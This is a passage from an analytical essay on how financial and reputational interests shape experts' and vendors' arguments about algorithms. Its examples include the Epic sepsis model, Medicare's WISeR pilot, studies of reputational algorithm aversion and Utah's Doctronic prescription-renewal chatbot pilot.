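Karandeep Singh, who led the study, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis, but had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and when. His team used a clinical definition and ignored scores that the model produced after doctors had intervened, since an alarm is of little use once the patient is on antibiotics. A firm that wants good results has little reason to look for a stricter test than the one its product has passed,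 even if everyone at the firm is honest.

Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, later showed that the model's score depended heavily on when the predictions were made. It was 87% when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from signs in the data that doctors were already worried.

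Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic replied to the 2021 study by saying customers could see Epic's accuracy measurements on a company website. That helps hospitals that have already bought the records system, but not outsiders. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports Singh's argument that Epic's modelling deserves extra scrutiny because Epic also controls the system on which rival models must run. In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had changed the model and its definition of sepsis, and was advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients first.

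Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of 100 AI products on sale in Europe for reading medical images. The other 36 had 237 papers, about half of which involved the vendor as author or funder. A 2025 follow-up found peer-reviewed evidence for about two-thirds of 173 products. This is an improvement, but a published paper may show only that a product is accurate on old images, not that patients benefit.

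### Paid to refuse

Vendors usually profit when customers believe an algorithm is accurate, but firms in a new pilot at Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, can profit from what the algorithm decides. The pilot, called WISeR, began in six states on 1 January 2026 and will run for six years, according to an official description in Congress.wiki's *Record* (2026). Private firms use "enhanced technologies" to check whether certain treatments meet Medicare's rules, before treatment or before Medicare pays for it.

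According to the *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the firms are paid when they refuse a request for a treatment but not when they approve one. To calculate the payment, CMS starts with the average that Medicare spends on that treatment in the region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the firm's accuracy and speed.

CMS nevertheless believes that the firms have no incentive to refuse treatment, according to DLA Piper (2026). The pilot's terms do include serious safeguards. A clinician must confirm every refusal. The firm loses its payment if a doctor resubmits the request successfully or wins an appeal. It can collect only once per patient for each treatment, however many times it reviews the request. CMS also audits decisions, and can cut a firm's payments or remove it from the pilot.

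The rules don't give the figures needed to judge whether these safeguards are enough. Suppose the average treatment costs $10,000 and a firm receives 10% of that for each treatment not given. It wrongly refuses 100 patients. The doctors of 80 of them resubmit and succeed, and each resubmission costs the firm $100 to handle. The firm spends $8,000 on these resubmissions and earns $20,000 from the 20 patients whose doctors gave up. Without audits, it would lose money on wrong refusals only if at least 91 of the 100 doctors persisted. A firm that refused only improper requests could also do well if there were enough of them.

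The doctors who object have a financial interest of their own, because many earn money from each treatment they provide. The American College of Physicians' *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process* (2025) warned of unintended consequences. The warning is reasonable, but a doctors' organisation could be expected to oppose outside checks on doctors' decisions even if the checks worked well.

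Total savings won't settle the matter. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* points out that much of the spending at issue is on skin substitutes, which doctors use to cover wounds. CMS expects a nationwide price change, separate from WISeR, to cut that spending by nearly 90% in 2026. It would be more useful to know what happened to the patients the firms refused. CMS plans to track hospital admissions, deaths and the use of other treatments, according to Federal Budget IQ's *WISeR Medicare Decision Technology Kicks Off*.

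### The radiologists' forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who also worked for Google, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Many radiologists disagreed, saying that they did much more than read images. They had at least as much to lose as the anaesthetists, so anyone who judged arguments by the speaker's income would have dismissed theirs.

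They turned out to be right about their jobs. In May 2025 Steve Lohr reported in the *New York Times* that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, although it used AI throughout the department. Deena Mousa wrote in *Works in Progress* the same year that American hospitals were offering a record 1,208 radiology training posts, and that radiologists earned an average of $520,000, up 48% since 2015. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

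Rising employment doesn't prove that radiologists read scans better than software does. Hospitals may need more radiologists because doctors order more scans, or because insurers and regulators expect a doctor to sign the report. The figures are also from 2025, and software has improved since. But the radiologists predicted the future of their own work better than a famous outsider who had much less at stake.

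### What happens when the fee changes

In most of these disputes, people took the side that suited their income, but that doesn't show that income decided their views. Anaesthetists, for example, see more sedation emergencies than other doctors do, and people who worry about such emergencies may be more likely to become anaesthetists. The choice of disputes also exaggerates the pattern. Professional associations lobby when their members' livelihoods are at risk, while doctors who dislike an algorithm that doesn't threaten their income seldom hire a lobbyist, so few people hear their doubts.

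Surveys have a similar weakness. Huisman and colleagues (2021) asked 1,041 radiologists and trainees about AI, and 38% said they feared it would replace them. Those who knew more about AI were less afraid and more positive about it. Learning about AI may have reduced their fear, but people who feel safe may also be more willing to learn about it.

In a small trial published in 1987, Hickson, Altemeier and Perrin randomly assigned trainee paediatricians at one clinic to receive either a salary or a fee for each visit. Those on fees scheduled about 30% more visits per child, and nearly all of the difference was in check-ups for healthy children. Some of the extra visits went beyond what professional guidelines recommended. But the financial incentive also did some good, because the doctors on fees missed fewer of the recommended check-ups and their patients made fewer emergency visits.

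Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, studied a much larger change. In 1997 Medicare merged many of its payment regions, which raised fees in some places and lowered them in others for reasons unrelated to local doctors' opinions. Where fees rose by 2%, doctors provided about 3% more care, and the increase was largest for treatments that patients could postpone or do without. Non-radiologists also provided more MRI scans, so fees seem to affect which technology doctors adopt.

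This is good evidence that money changes what doctors do, but neither study measured what they believed. The paediatricians on fees may have thought that healthy children needed more check-ups, or they may have known that some visits were unnecessary. If the state put the chair of Harris's parole board on a fixed salary, she would probably hold fewer unnecessary hearings, but her opinion of the table might not improve.

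## Can concern for reputation make an expert override a better algorithm?

Even on a fixed salary, the chair of Harris's board would have a reason to disagree with the table. If she always follows it, the legislature may wonder why it pays her. Disagreeing occasionally suggests that she knows something the clerk doesn't, and few legislators will check whether she does.

*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which a worker overrides an algorithm he knows is more accurate than he is, because following it would make him look unskilled. The worker has no dislike of machines and no mistaken beliefs.

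### One worker, one algorithm, one manager

A manager asks a worker to predict which of two equally likely things will happen, for example whether the firm will run short of cash next quarter. Half of all workers are highly skilled and half are not. Each worker knows which kind he is, but the manager doesn't. In Weitzner's numerical example, a low-skill worker's own opinion is right 55% of the time, the algorithm is right 60% of the time, and a high-skill worker's own opinion is right 62% of the time. The model has four steps:

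1. The worker forms his own opinion, which nobody else can see.
2. The worker and the manager both see the algorithm's forecast.
3. The worker gives the manager his forecast, which either agrees with the algorithm or overrides it.
4. The outcome becomes known, and the manager revises her estimate of the chance that the worker is highly skilled.

The worker cares only about that estimate, because his future pay depends on it. Without an algorithm, this would do no harm. Being right would be his only way to look skilled, so he would report his honest opinion.

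With an algorithm available, the firm would do best if low-skill workers always copied it and high-skill workers always gave their own opinion. Forecasts would then be right 61% of the time. But only high-skill workers would override the algorithm, so the manager would take any override as proof of high skill, even if the forecast turned out to be wrong. When a worker agreed with the algorithm, the manager would put his chance of being highly skilled at only 38% if the forecast was right and 28% if it was wrong. Low-skill workers would therefore start overriding too.

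They wouldn't do so every time they disagreed with the algorithm. If they did, an override would no longer prove anything, and the manager would go back to judging workers by their accuracy. When a low-skill worker disagrees with the algorithm, he is right only 45% of the time, so he would then look better by copying it. Weitzner shows that the two pressures balance at exactly one point, where a low-skill worker does equally well by yielding or overriding. (The model also has solutions in which forecasts carry no information at all, which he sets aside.)

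In the example, low-skill workers defer to the algorithm in only about 1.5% of disagreements, because they want to show that they are worth keeping. With these overrides, the workers' forecasts are right 58.5% of the time on average, so the firm would do better to dismiss the workers and use the algorithm alone.

The 1.5% figure is low because the three accuracies are close together, so overriding the algorithm loses little accuracy. The table compares Weitzner's example with an invented one in which the accuracies are further apart.

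| | Weitzner's example | Wider gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of low-skill workers' own opinions | 55% | 55% |
| Accuracy of high-skill workers' own opinions | 62% | 90% |
| Disagreements in which low-skill workers yield | 1.5% | 54% |
| Average accuracy of workers with no algorithm | 58.5% | 72.5% |
| Average accuracy of workers who have the algorithm | 58.5% | 79.3% |
| Accuracy of the algorithm alone | 60% | 80% |
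| Average accuracy if workers used it efficiently | 61% | 85% |

In Weitzner's example, giving workers the algorithm adds one correct forecast in about 2,700. With the wider gaps, it adds about one in 15, but the workers still do slightly worse than the algorithm alone. This can happen only if the workers' average accuracy without the algorithm is lower than the algorithm's, as it is in both examples.

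Weitzner also proves that low-skill workers defer to the algorithm more often as it improves, because overriding a better algorithm is more likely to produce a wrong forecast. High-skill workers also disagree with a better algorithm less often, so an override is weaker evidence of skill.

### When the pressure disappears

The model depends on the manager seeing the algorithm's forecast. If only the worker saw it, the manager couldn't tell whether he had overridden it, and he could copy it without embarrassment. Weitzner doubts that firms could keep the forecast from managers, because the people who maintain an algorithm need to see its forecasts, and a firm that promised not to look would be tempted to look anyway to find out which workers were skilled. A parole board couldn't easily hide the forecast either, since anyone with Harris's file can use the table to calculate the score.

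A manager could instead ask for the worker's forecast before showing him the algorithm's. He would then answer honestly, but she wouldn't know whether he was skilled enough to trust over the algorithm. Weitzner considers this a poor remedy because the worker's own forecast would be less accurate. In Weitzner's example, however, the manager would be right 60% of the time if she always used the algorithm's forecast, compared with 58.5% when the worker sees that forecast before giving his own.

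A long track record would also weaken the pressure. After 20 forecasts, a typical high-skill worker would have about 12 right and a typical low-skill worker 11, so the manager could learn very little from their records. After 1,000 forecasts they would have about 620 and 550 right, and she would no longer need to judge their skill by their overrides. Weitzner therefore applies the model to important decisions that people make fairly rarely, such as investments. Parole decisions are more frequent. The model also assumes that the outcome becomes known whatever the worker decides, but if the board keeps Harris in prison, nobody finds out what he would have done.

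Job security should help too. If the firm guaranteed the worker's pay for years regardless of his record, he would have no reason to override the algorithm just to look skilled. Weitzner thinks such contracts are rare partly because they would attract low-skill workers, while high-skill workers would leave for better offers.

The model's least realistic assumption may be that workers know how good they are. An overconfident expert will override the algorithm because she sincerely thinks she is better, and her decisions may look just like those of someone protecting a reputation. The model also can't explain why Dietvorst's participants, who had no manager to impress, preferred their own forecasts. To find out whether reputation matters, researchers have to test whether people think less of experts who rely on algorithms, and whether experts behave differently when watched.

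### What patients and colleagues think

Patients seem to rate doctors lower for using a computer aid. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007), in *Patients derogate physicians who use a computer-assisted diagnostic aid*, asked students to imagine having a possible ankle fracture or a possible blood clot in a deep vein. Each student read about a doctor who used no computer aid, an unspecified aid, or one developed at a prestigious medical centre. According to a summary by Karnopp, Morrison and Shaffer (2008), in *Diagnostic aids and overall physician ratings*, students gave the doctors who used an aid lower ratings for diagnostic ability, professionalism and overall satisfaction.

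This seems to fit the model, but patients don't object to every kind of help. In *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?* (2013), Shaffer, Probst and colleagues tested whether patients objected to the computer or to the doctor's need for advice. According to ECRI's *Why Are Patients More Concerned When Physicians Use Decision Support Tools?* (2013), people rated doctors who decided alone or consulted colleagues more highly than doctors who used a computer aid. Weitzner says his model applies to any forecast that both the worker and the manager can see, so by that model a doctor who visibly relies on a colleague's diagnosis should lose standing too. Patients may be reacting to something about computers rather than inferring how skilled the doctor is.

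Shaffer told American Medical News (2013) that the reason was unclear, but suggested that the computer might seem to intrude on the doctor-patient relationship. She also pointed out that people reading a scenario don't see a white coat or degrees on the wall, so they may have less confidence in the doctor than they would at a real appointment. However, one might have expected the college students in the study to like computers, since they had grown up with them.

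Colleagues judge each other in much the same way. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) ran four experiments with 4,439 people. Participants expected others to think them less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and others did judge AI users this way. The researchers' poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), reports that in a hiring task with real incentives, people who didn't use AI were less likely to hire those who did. If this result holds up, the penalty may shrink as more managers use AI.

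Nolan's hiring managers may therefore have been realistic in expecting to lose credit if they used a structured interview. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed 1,026 engineers a piece of Python code that another engineer had supposedly written, with or without AI. The code was always the same, but the engineers rated its author's competence 9% lower on average if they believed that AI had helped. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. The difference between men and women is hard to explain as a sensible judgement of skill, since a woman's use of AI should reveal no more about her ability than a man's does about his.

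*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) cites an experiment by Haiyang Yang and colleagues in which physicians thought peers who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills.

The size of the penalty depends on the task. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research by Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), who found that people were criticised much less for using AI for practical jobs, including writing code, than for social ones. That doesn't necessarily contradict the engineers' ratings. People may accept someone using AI to write code but still think that person is a weaker programmer.

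### Working under observation

Almog also ran the most direct test of whether such judgements change how people work. He hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as dogs, clocks and trucks. For each image, they chose a category, then saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. Almog told them the AI was right 85% of the time. Their first answers were right about 55% of the time, and no worker's first answers were more accurate than the AI's.

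A human resources specialist then scored the workers to help decide which 30% would get a second job at double the pay. For a third of the workers, chosen at random, the specialist saw only how many of their final answers were right. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist's instructions were to pick the people who would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI.

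Workers switched to the AI's answer on 30.5% of images when their switches were private and 26.2% when they were visible. Their final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. The observed workers were no better at spotting bad recommendations. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the unobserved workers' switches, accuracy fell by almost the same amount.

He also told half of the observed workers that the specialist had heard about their good records on Upwork. This made no difference, and some workers said it had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

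In some ways these results go beyond Weitzner's model. His manager judges a worker on one forecast, whereas the specialist saw each worker's accuracy over 50 images. Weitzner also assumes that some workers are better than the algorithm, but none of Almog's workers were. They should therefore have gained little by overriding the AI, but they still did it. Almog had fixed the number of second jobs in advance so that workers would worry less about the AI taking their work, which makes concern about how they looked a more likely explanation.

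Their concern was probably justified. Almog later had 93 of the rehired workers score other people's records, and the scorers could earn more by picking accurate partners. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a person's score by 1 point, while each extra percentage point of switching to the AI lowered it by 0.36. Three switches therefore lowered a score slightly more than one wrong answer did. This penalty would make sense only if, among equally accurate people, those who relied more on the AI did worse the next time.

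Almog's own model shows what such a penalty does to a worker's decisions. When she disagrees with the AI, she should switch if

p ≤ κ − λ

where p is how likely she thought her answer was to be right before she saw the recommendation, κ is how often the AI is right, and λ is the penalty for switching, measured in accuracy. With no penalty and an AI that is right 85% of the time, she should keep her answer only if she was more than 85% sure of it. If λ is 0.36, as the rehired workers' scoring implies, she should keep any answer that she was more than 49% sure of. Whenever she keeps an answer that she was between 49% and 85% sure of, she can expect a better score but more wrong answers. The real workers didn't go nearly so far. They switched in about 56% of disagreements when observed, compared with 64% when unobserved.

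Even a guaranteed salary might not remove this effect. In an earlier experiment, Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, gave 220 people the same kind of task, with a $5 bonus if a randomly chosen answer was right. Everyone had to join a short video call afterwards to hear whether they had won. Half knew that the researcher would also compare their use of AI with the average. Nobody could gain or lose money from the impression they made, and they were unlikely to meet the researcher again. The people expecting this comparison used the AI's answers 4.5 percentage points less often than the others, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower.

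Neither experiment involved experts making difficult decisions about people. A doctor or a parole board member has a more valuable reputation to protect, but is also more likely to have private information that justifies an override.

### Umpires under review

Professional tennis provides evidence about experts whose mistakes an algorithm exposes in public. In 2006, tournaments began to let players challenge line calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed and displays the result on a stadium screen. Officials make their calls before they see the result, so they can't copy or override Hawk-Eye, but they know the result may contradict their call in front of the crowd.

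*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 men's tennis matches played before players could challenge calls with 589 played afterwards. Hawk-Eye was already recording where balls landed in the earlier matches. Once players could challenge, officials called more of the closest balls in. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, for balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, and fell by 4.1 points for balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it. Across all balls within 100 mm of the line, officials made slightly fewer mistakes, but the difference could be due to chance.

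The likely reason is that wrongly calling a ball out is more embarrassing to correct than wrongly letting play continue. If an official lets play continue and Hawk-Eye shows that the ball was out, the point is normally settled. If an official wrongly calls a ball out, the rally has already stopped, and the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start another argument. During matches, officials also tended to avoid repeating a kind of mistake after Hawk-Eye overturned it, and the shift was larger if the call had wrongly stopped play.

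The tournaments weren't chosen at random, and when Almog and colleagues looked only at events with matches from both periods, the change in mistakes was about a third smaller and could have been due to chance. They also can't separate the effect of embarrassment from that of wanting to avoid arguments or learning from the corrections. But the study suggests that scrutiny can change which mistakes experts make without making them less accurate overall. A parole board under similar scrutiny might hold more harmless prisoners or release more dangerous ones, depending on which mistake was more awkward to explain.

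### Cover for a mistake

Concern for reputation can also push experts towards an algorithm, since a board member who followed the table can cite it in her defence if a parolee offends again. In Almog's rule, λ is then negative, because the people judging her reward agreement with the algorithm. If the algorithm is right 85% of the time and λ is −0.10, she would give up an answer she was 90% sure of.

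Participants in the 2013 experiments by Shaffer and colleagues thought that doctors who used a computer aid were less capable, but The Hospitalist reports that they also held those doctors less responsible for bad outcomes. A doctor who wants to impress patients therefore has a reason to avoid the computer, while one who fears complaints or lawsuits has a reason to use it. The experiments used imaginary patients, however, and a lawyer or a grieving family might be less forgiving.

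Some evidence also comes from real decisions. Almog and colleagues cite research by Alex Albright on bail, in which a recommendation to be lenient affected judges' decisions even when the information about the defendant's risk stayed the same. The recommendation may therefore have worked by giving judges someone else to blame if the defendant offended again.

Which pressure is stronger probably depends on which mistakes other people can see. Newspapers would report a burglary by a man the board had released against the table's recommendation, but nobody could show that a man it had kept in prison against the recommendation would have been harmless. A member worried about her reputation would therefore feel free to override the table when it favours release, but reluctant to when it favours prison.

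## How can a performance-based case be told from an interested one?

The chair of Harris's parole board tells the legislature that the points table is dangerous. She has a fee and a reputation to protect, so she might say this even if the table were sound. The legislators can examine any evidence she has given them for the claim, even though they can't know her motives.

### When a motive matters

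Suppose a woman who earns a fee for every parole hearing defends the parole board's judgement against a prediction table. She brings the files of last year's 400 parolees, which show that the board was right about 300 of them and the table about 270. A legislator who dismisses this evidence because of her fee commits the genetic fallacy, which means rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Anyone can recount the files, and the totals won't depend on who asked for the count. Her fee is a good reason to recount them and to ask whether she left out a worse year.

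Now suppose she brings no files, and says that in twenty years she has often seen the board notice things the table misses. The legislators have only her word for this, and her fee makes her word weaker evidence. Her motive matters a good deal to how far anyone should trust testimony they can't check, but it has no bearing on whether a checkable argument is right. Many claims mix the two kinds of evidence. For example, a percentage taken from files that nobody else may open looks like a measurement, but listeners still have to take the speaker's word for it.

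In a 2001 paper, *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, whether other experts agree with them, what others think of their competence (including formal qualifications), their interests and biases, and their past records.

Laypeople often can't judge the arguments directly, because only a specialist could check the premises, but they can watch the experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other keeps repeating himself, that is some evidence for the first, though a quick debater isn't always right. Agreement among experts can mislead too, because followers who would have endorsed their leader whatever he said add no evidence that he is right.

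Track records are more useful because a layperson can sometimes check them. Anyone can check whether an eclipse happens on the predicted date, even if they couldn't have calculated the date themselves. They can check parole forecasts in the same way, at least for the prisoners whom the board releases.

Goldman thought that if a layperson has good evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about a second, and nothing else to go on, they should trust the second. This is sensible, but it seldom settles a dispute about algorithms, because both sides usually have interests.

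### What a warning is worth

Bayes' rule gives a more exact way to discount an interested speaker. In its odds form, it is:

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a statement is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a state thinks a new prescribing system is as likely to be unsafe as safe, so the odds are 1 to 1. The medical profession would call the system unsafe with probability 0.95 if it were unsafe and 0.80 if it were safe. A warning multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, which raises the state's estimate of the probability that the system is unsafe from 50% to 54%. The change is small because the profession would probably have warned even if the system were safe.

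If the profession instead admits that the system is safe, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.20, or 0.25, and the probability that the system is unsafe falls from 50% to 20%. The table also includes two other invented speakers, a company that sells the system and a group with nothing at stake.

| Speaker | Chance of a warning if the system is unsafe | Chance of a warning if it is safe | State's estimate that it is unsafe after a warning | State's estimate after an assurance |
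|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | 0.95 | 0.80 | 54% | 20% |
| Company | 0.20 | 0.05 | 80% | 46% |
| Group with no stake | 0.90 | 0.20 | 82% | 11% |

If the profession warns and the company reassures, the two likelihood ratios cancel out and the state's estimate returns to 50%.

Counting the organisations that issue a warning doesn't help much either. If six medical organisations each reached a verdict independently, with the same probabilities as the profession in the table, six warnings would raise the state's estimate from 50% to 74%. But if the six share the same interest and have read the same reports, their warnings together are little more evidence than one, so the estimate should stay near 54%.

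Under the formula, a profession's opposition is evidence that a system is safe only if the profession is more likely to attack safe systems than unsafe ones, which would put the ratio below 1. A profession that warned about every system, safe or unsafe, would have a ratio of 1 and leave the state's estimate unchanged. A profession might attack safe systems more often, because a system that works threatens more jobs than one that fails, but anyone who treats its opposition as a good sign needs evidence that it does.

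The method's weakness is that someone has to supply the probabilities. Nobody has counted how often doctors' organisations warn against systems that later prove safe, so a person who dislikes doctors can choose a figure that makes their warnings worthless. The calculation also reduces the whole statement to "safe" or "unsafe", although any reasons the speaker gives that the state can check are separate evidence.

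### Talk and proof

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an interested expert can convey when nobody can check the expert's claims. Suppose the risk from a system is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The state wants a level of caution equal to the risk, and the profession wants a level higher by some amount b.

If the state believed exact figures, the profession would add b to each one, and the state would learn to ignore them. Only vaguer statements can be credible. When b is 0.1, the most the profession can credibly report is whether the risk is "low" or "high". It says "low" if the risk is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise, and the state sets its caution at the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. At a risk of exactly 0.3, the profession would like a caution of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so it has no reason to misreport.

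In general, the dividing line is at 1/2 − 2b. The line moves down as the conflict, b, grows, and disappears when b reaches 0.25. The profession would then say "high" whatever the risk, so the state would learn nothing. This also hurts the profession, because the state won't listen even when the danger is real.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied a more hopeful situation in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). Their speakers can withhold facts but can't lie, because the listener can verify whatever they disclose. A sceptical listener then assumes the worst about anything withheld. If four companies have systems that are right 99%, 95%, 90% and 80% of the time, the company with 99% publishes its figure. Buyers now assume that any silent company has 95% at best, so the company with 95% publishes too, to avoid being taken for something worse. The company with 90% publishes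 for the same reason, and buyers can then infer that the company still silent has the least accurate system.

This works only if listeners know what figures a company ought to have. A company may be silent because it has never measured its error rate, so a company with a bad rate can pretend that it hasn't measured it either. Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition between interested parties can make up for a less shrewd listener, as long as someone has both the evidence and the motive to correct the listener whenever the listener is about to make a mistake. A legislature could therefore ask the table's supplier and the board to find fault with each other's figures.

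### Questions to put to either side

A few practical tests follow, which a listener can apply to a parole board or a software company alike:

1. Does the argument name a task, a measure and a result that would change the speaker's mind?
2. Does the speaker hold both methods to one standard?
3. Does the speaker follow performance where their own stake points the other way?
4. Does the speaker accept being scored?
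5. Is the remedy no wider than the harm?

The chair could say that the board will be right about more of next year's parolees than the table, and that she will drop her objection if it isn't. Somebody who only wanted to protect a fee would avoid saying this, because she might lose it. But a skilled advocate can choose a measure that favours their side, or demand a result no method could reach, such as no parolee ever reoffending. An honest expert may also be unable to name a result because the system is new and nobody has collected any.

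Critics of an algorithm often compare it with a perfect expert, while vendors tend to compare it with a tired one. Testing both methods on the same cases removes most of this bias. There can still be good reasons to hold them to different standards. For example, a doctor who misremembers a drug interaction harms some of her own patients, while a fault in a program can affect every patient who takes the drug.

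In 1986 Robert Holt accepted the performance evidence against his own interest, conceding that computers combine facts better than clinicians like himself. Such concessions deserve extra weight, as the 20% in the table illustrates. But they are rare, and a speaker can make a small one to gain trust for a larger claim. Outsiders may also be wrong about which conclusion serves the speaker's interest.

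Refusing to be scored suggests that a speaker expects to do badly, because, as Milgrom and Roberts argued, people who expect to score well have a reason to agree. But this inference holds only if the scoring is fair. The doctors who competed against the AI system MIRA were marked wrong for writing "continue home meds", and a doctor would have been right to refuse those terms. A speaker who chooses the scorer also risks little by agreeing to be scored.

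Another test is whether the proposed remedy fits the fault. Suppose the table forecasts badly for women because its makers used only men's records. The state could stop using it for women until somebody refits it. A board member who wants to abolish it for everyone is asking for more than her argument supports, and the extra may be her real aim. However, if nobody can tell which cases are going wrong, abandoning the table altogether may be the only safe course. An argument can fail several of these tests and still be correct, but the listener then has to rely more on the speaker's word.

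### The prescription chatbot

In 2024 Utah's legislature set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend rules for companies that want to try out AI. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with a company called Doctronic (*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). Since January 2026 a Doctronic chatbot has handled Utah residents' requests to renew prescriptions.

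The patient proves their identity and photographs the bottle or its label, and the software checks the prescription against a pharmacy database. The chatbot then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses. It either recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It covers about 190 common drugs and can't start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

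Under the agreement, a doctor approves every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on, they check 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

On 20 April, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it began. They argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment because a patient may have developed side effects or started another drug. They also argued that "financial motivations" had overridden patient safety.

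The state refused the next day. Its letter, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), pointed out that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill, denied that the state had any interest in a company's finances, and invited the board to examine how often doctors agreed with the AI.

### How the board's case holds up

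The board named a task but didn't say how to measure performance on it or what result would satisfy the board. It cited no data about Doctronic, though the state hadn't yet published any. It didn't compare the chatbot with what doctors do now. Doctronic's proposal to the state claimed that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. The company has an interest in saying so, but the claim is easy to check against a sample of Utah medical records. If it's true, the board was comparing the chatbot with an assessment that many patients never get.

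The suspension the board proposed was too broad for April, when a doctor still reviewed every prescription from the chatbot before it went to a pharmacy. The danger the board described would arise mainly in the later phases, so it could have asked the state to delay those. But it asked only for a suspension "pending further discussion", and because nobody had consulted the board, it may have seen no other way to get a discussion.

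The eight doctors and three physician assistants who signed the letter belong to professions that prescribe for a living, but it isn't obvious whether they would gain or lose from automated refills. Refill requests take up a lot of doctors' time, and many might be glad to lose the work. But a request can also lead to a paid appointment, and a chatbot that renews prescriptions today might take over better-paid tasks later. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer organisation that earns nothing from refills, supported the board's call. Its support counts for more than another doctors' group's would, though consumer campaigners may be readier than most people to call for a halt.

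Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license medical AI, attributed the resistance mainly to doctors' economic fears, according to KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*. A co-founder of the AI software company Palantir set up the institute, so economic motives could be attributed to Meier's side too. A patient who takes a blood thinner can't judge from either side's motives whether AI prescribing is safe.

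Alan Smith, the board's chair, made a better argument when he spoke for himself. He told the same reporters that the list of drugs included blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. Any pharmacologist can check that claim, regardless of what Smith earns. In response to safety concerns, the state has since removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

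The state's reply was convincing about the first phase but less so about the last, when most renewals would reach the pharmacy without a doctor seeing them. The state promised to begin the last phase only if the AI proved safe in the first two, but it didn't specify what results would count as safe. It also promised that clinicians would still check a random sample of the AI's decisions. The state has a stake in the outcome too, even if it has no money in the company. It had announced the pilot in a press release headed *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, so a failure would embarrass its officials.

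### Doctronic's figures

When the pilot began, Fortune (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matched human clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. The figure comes from a study of 500 remote urgent-care consultations, which did not test the renewal process. It refers to treatment plans; the system's first choice of diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. The company's own scientists wrote the study, and KSL reports that it had received no independent review.

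The diagnoses differed in about 95 of the 500 cases, but the treatment plans differed in only four, so at least 91 patients had plans that counted as matching although their diagnoses did not. That may be fair, because doctors treat many minor illnesses in the same way, but a loose definition of a match would also produce this result.

Doctronic also changed its measure of success partway through. It treated agreement with a clinician as a success, then reported that where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred the system's in 36.1% of cases. Asking experts to settle disagreements is reasonable, but Doctronic's summary in the proposal left out how often they preferred the clinician's.

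Even a flawless study of urgent care would provide little evidence about prescription renewals, because an urgent-care doctor has to diagnose a patient who has just fallen ill, while someone renewing a prescription has to notice whether anything has changed since another doctor wrote it. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told KSL that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

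Utah published figures in May covering the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the others, which then went to a second doctor. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors thought the renewal was appropriate.

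Out of 1,000 requests, the chatbot would recommend renewing 720. The first doctor would approve about 655 of those and question about 65. The second would approve about 43 of those 65, leaving about 22 that neither doctor would approve on the information available.

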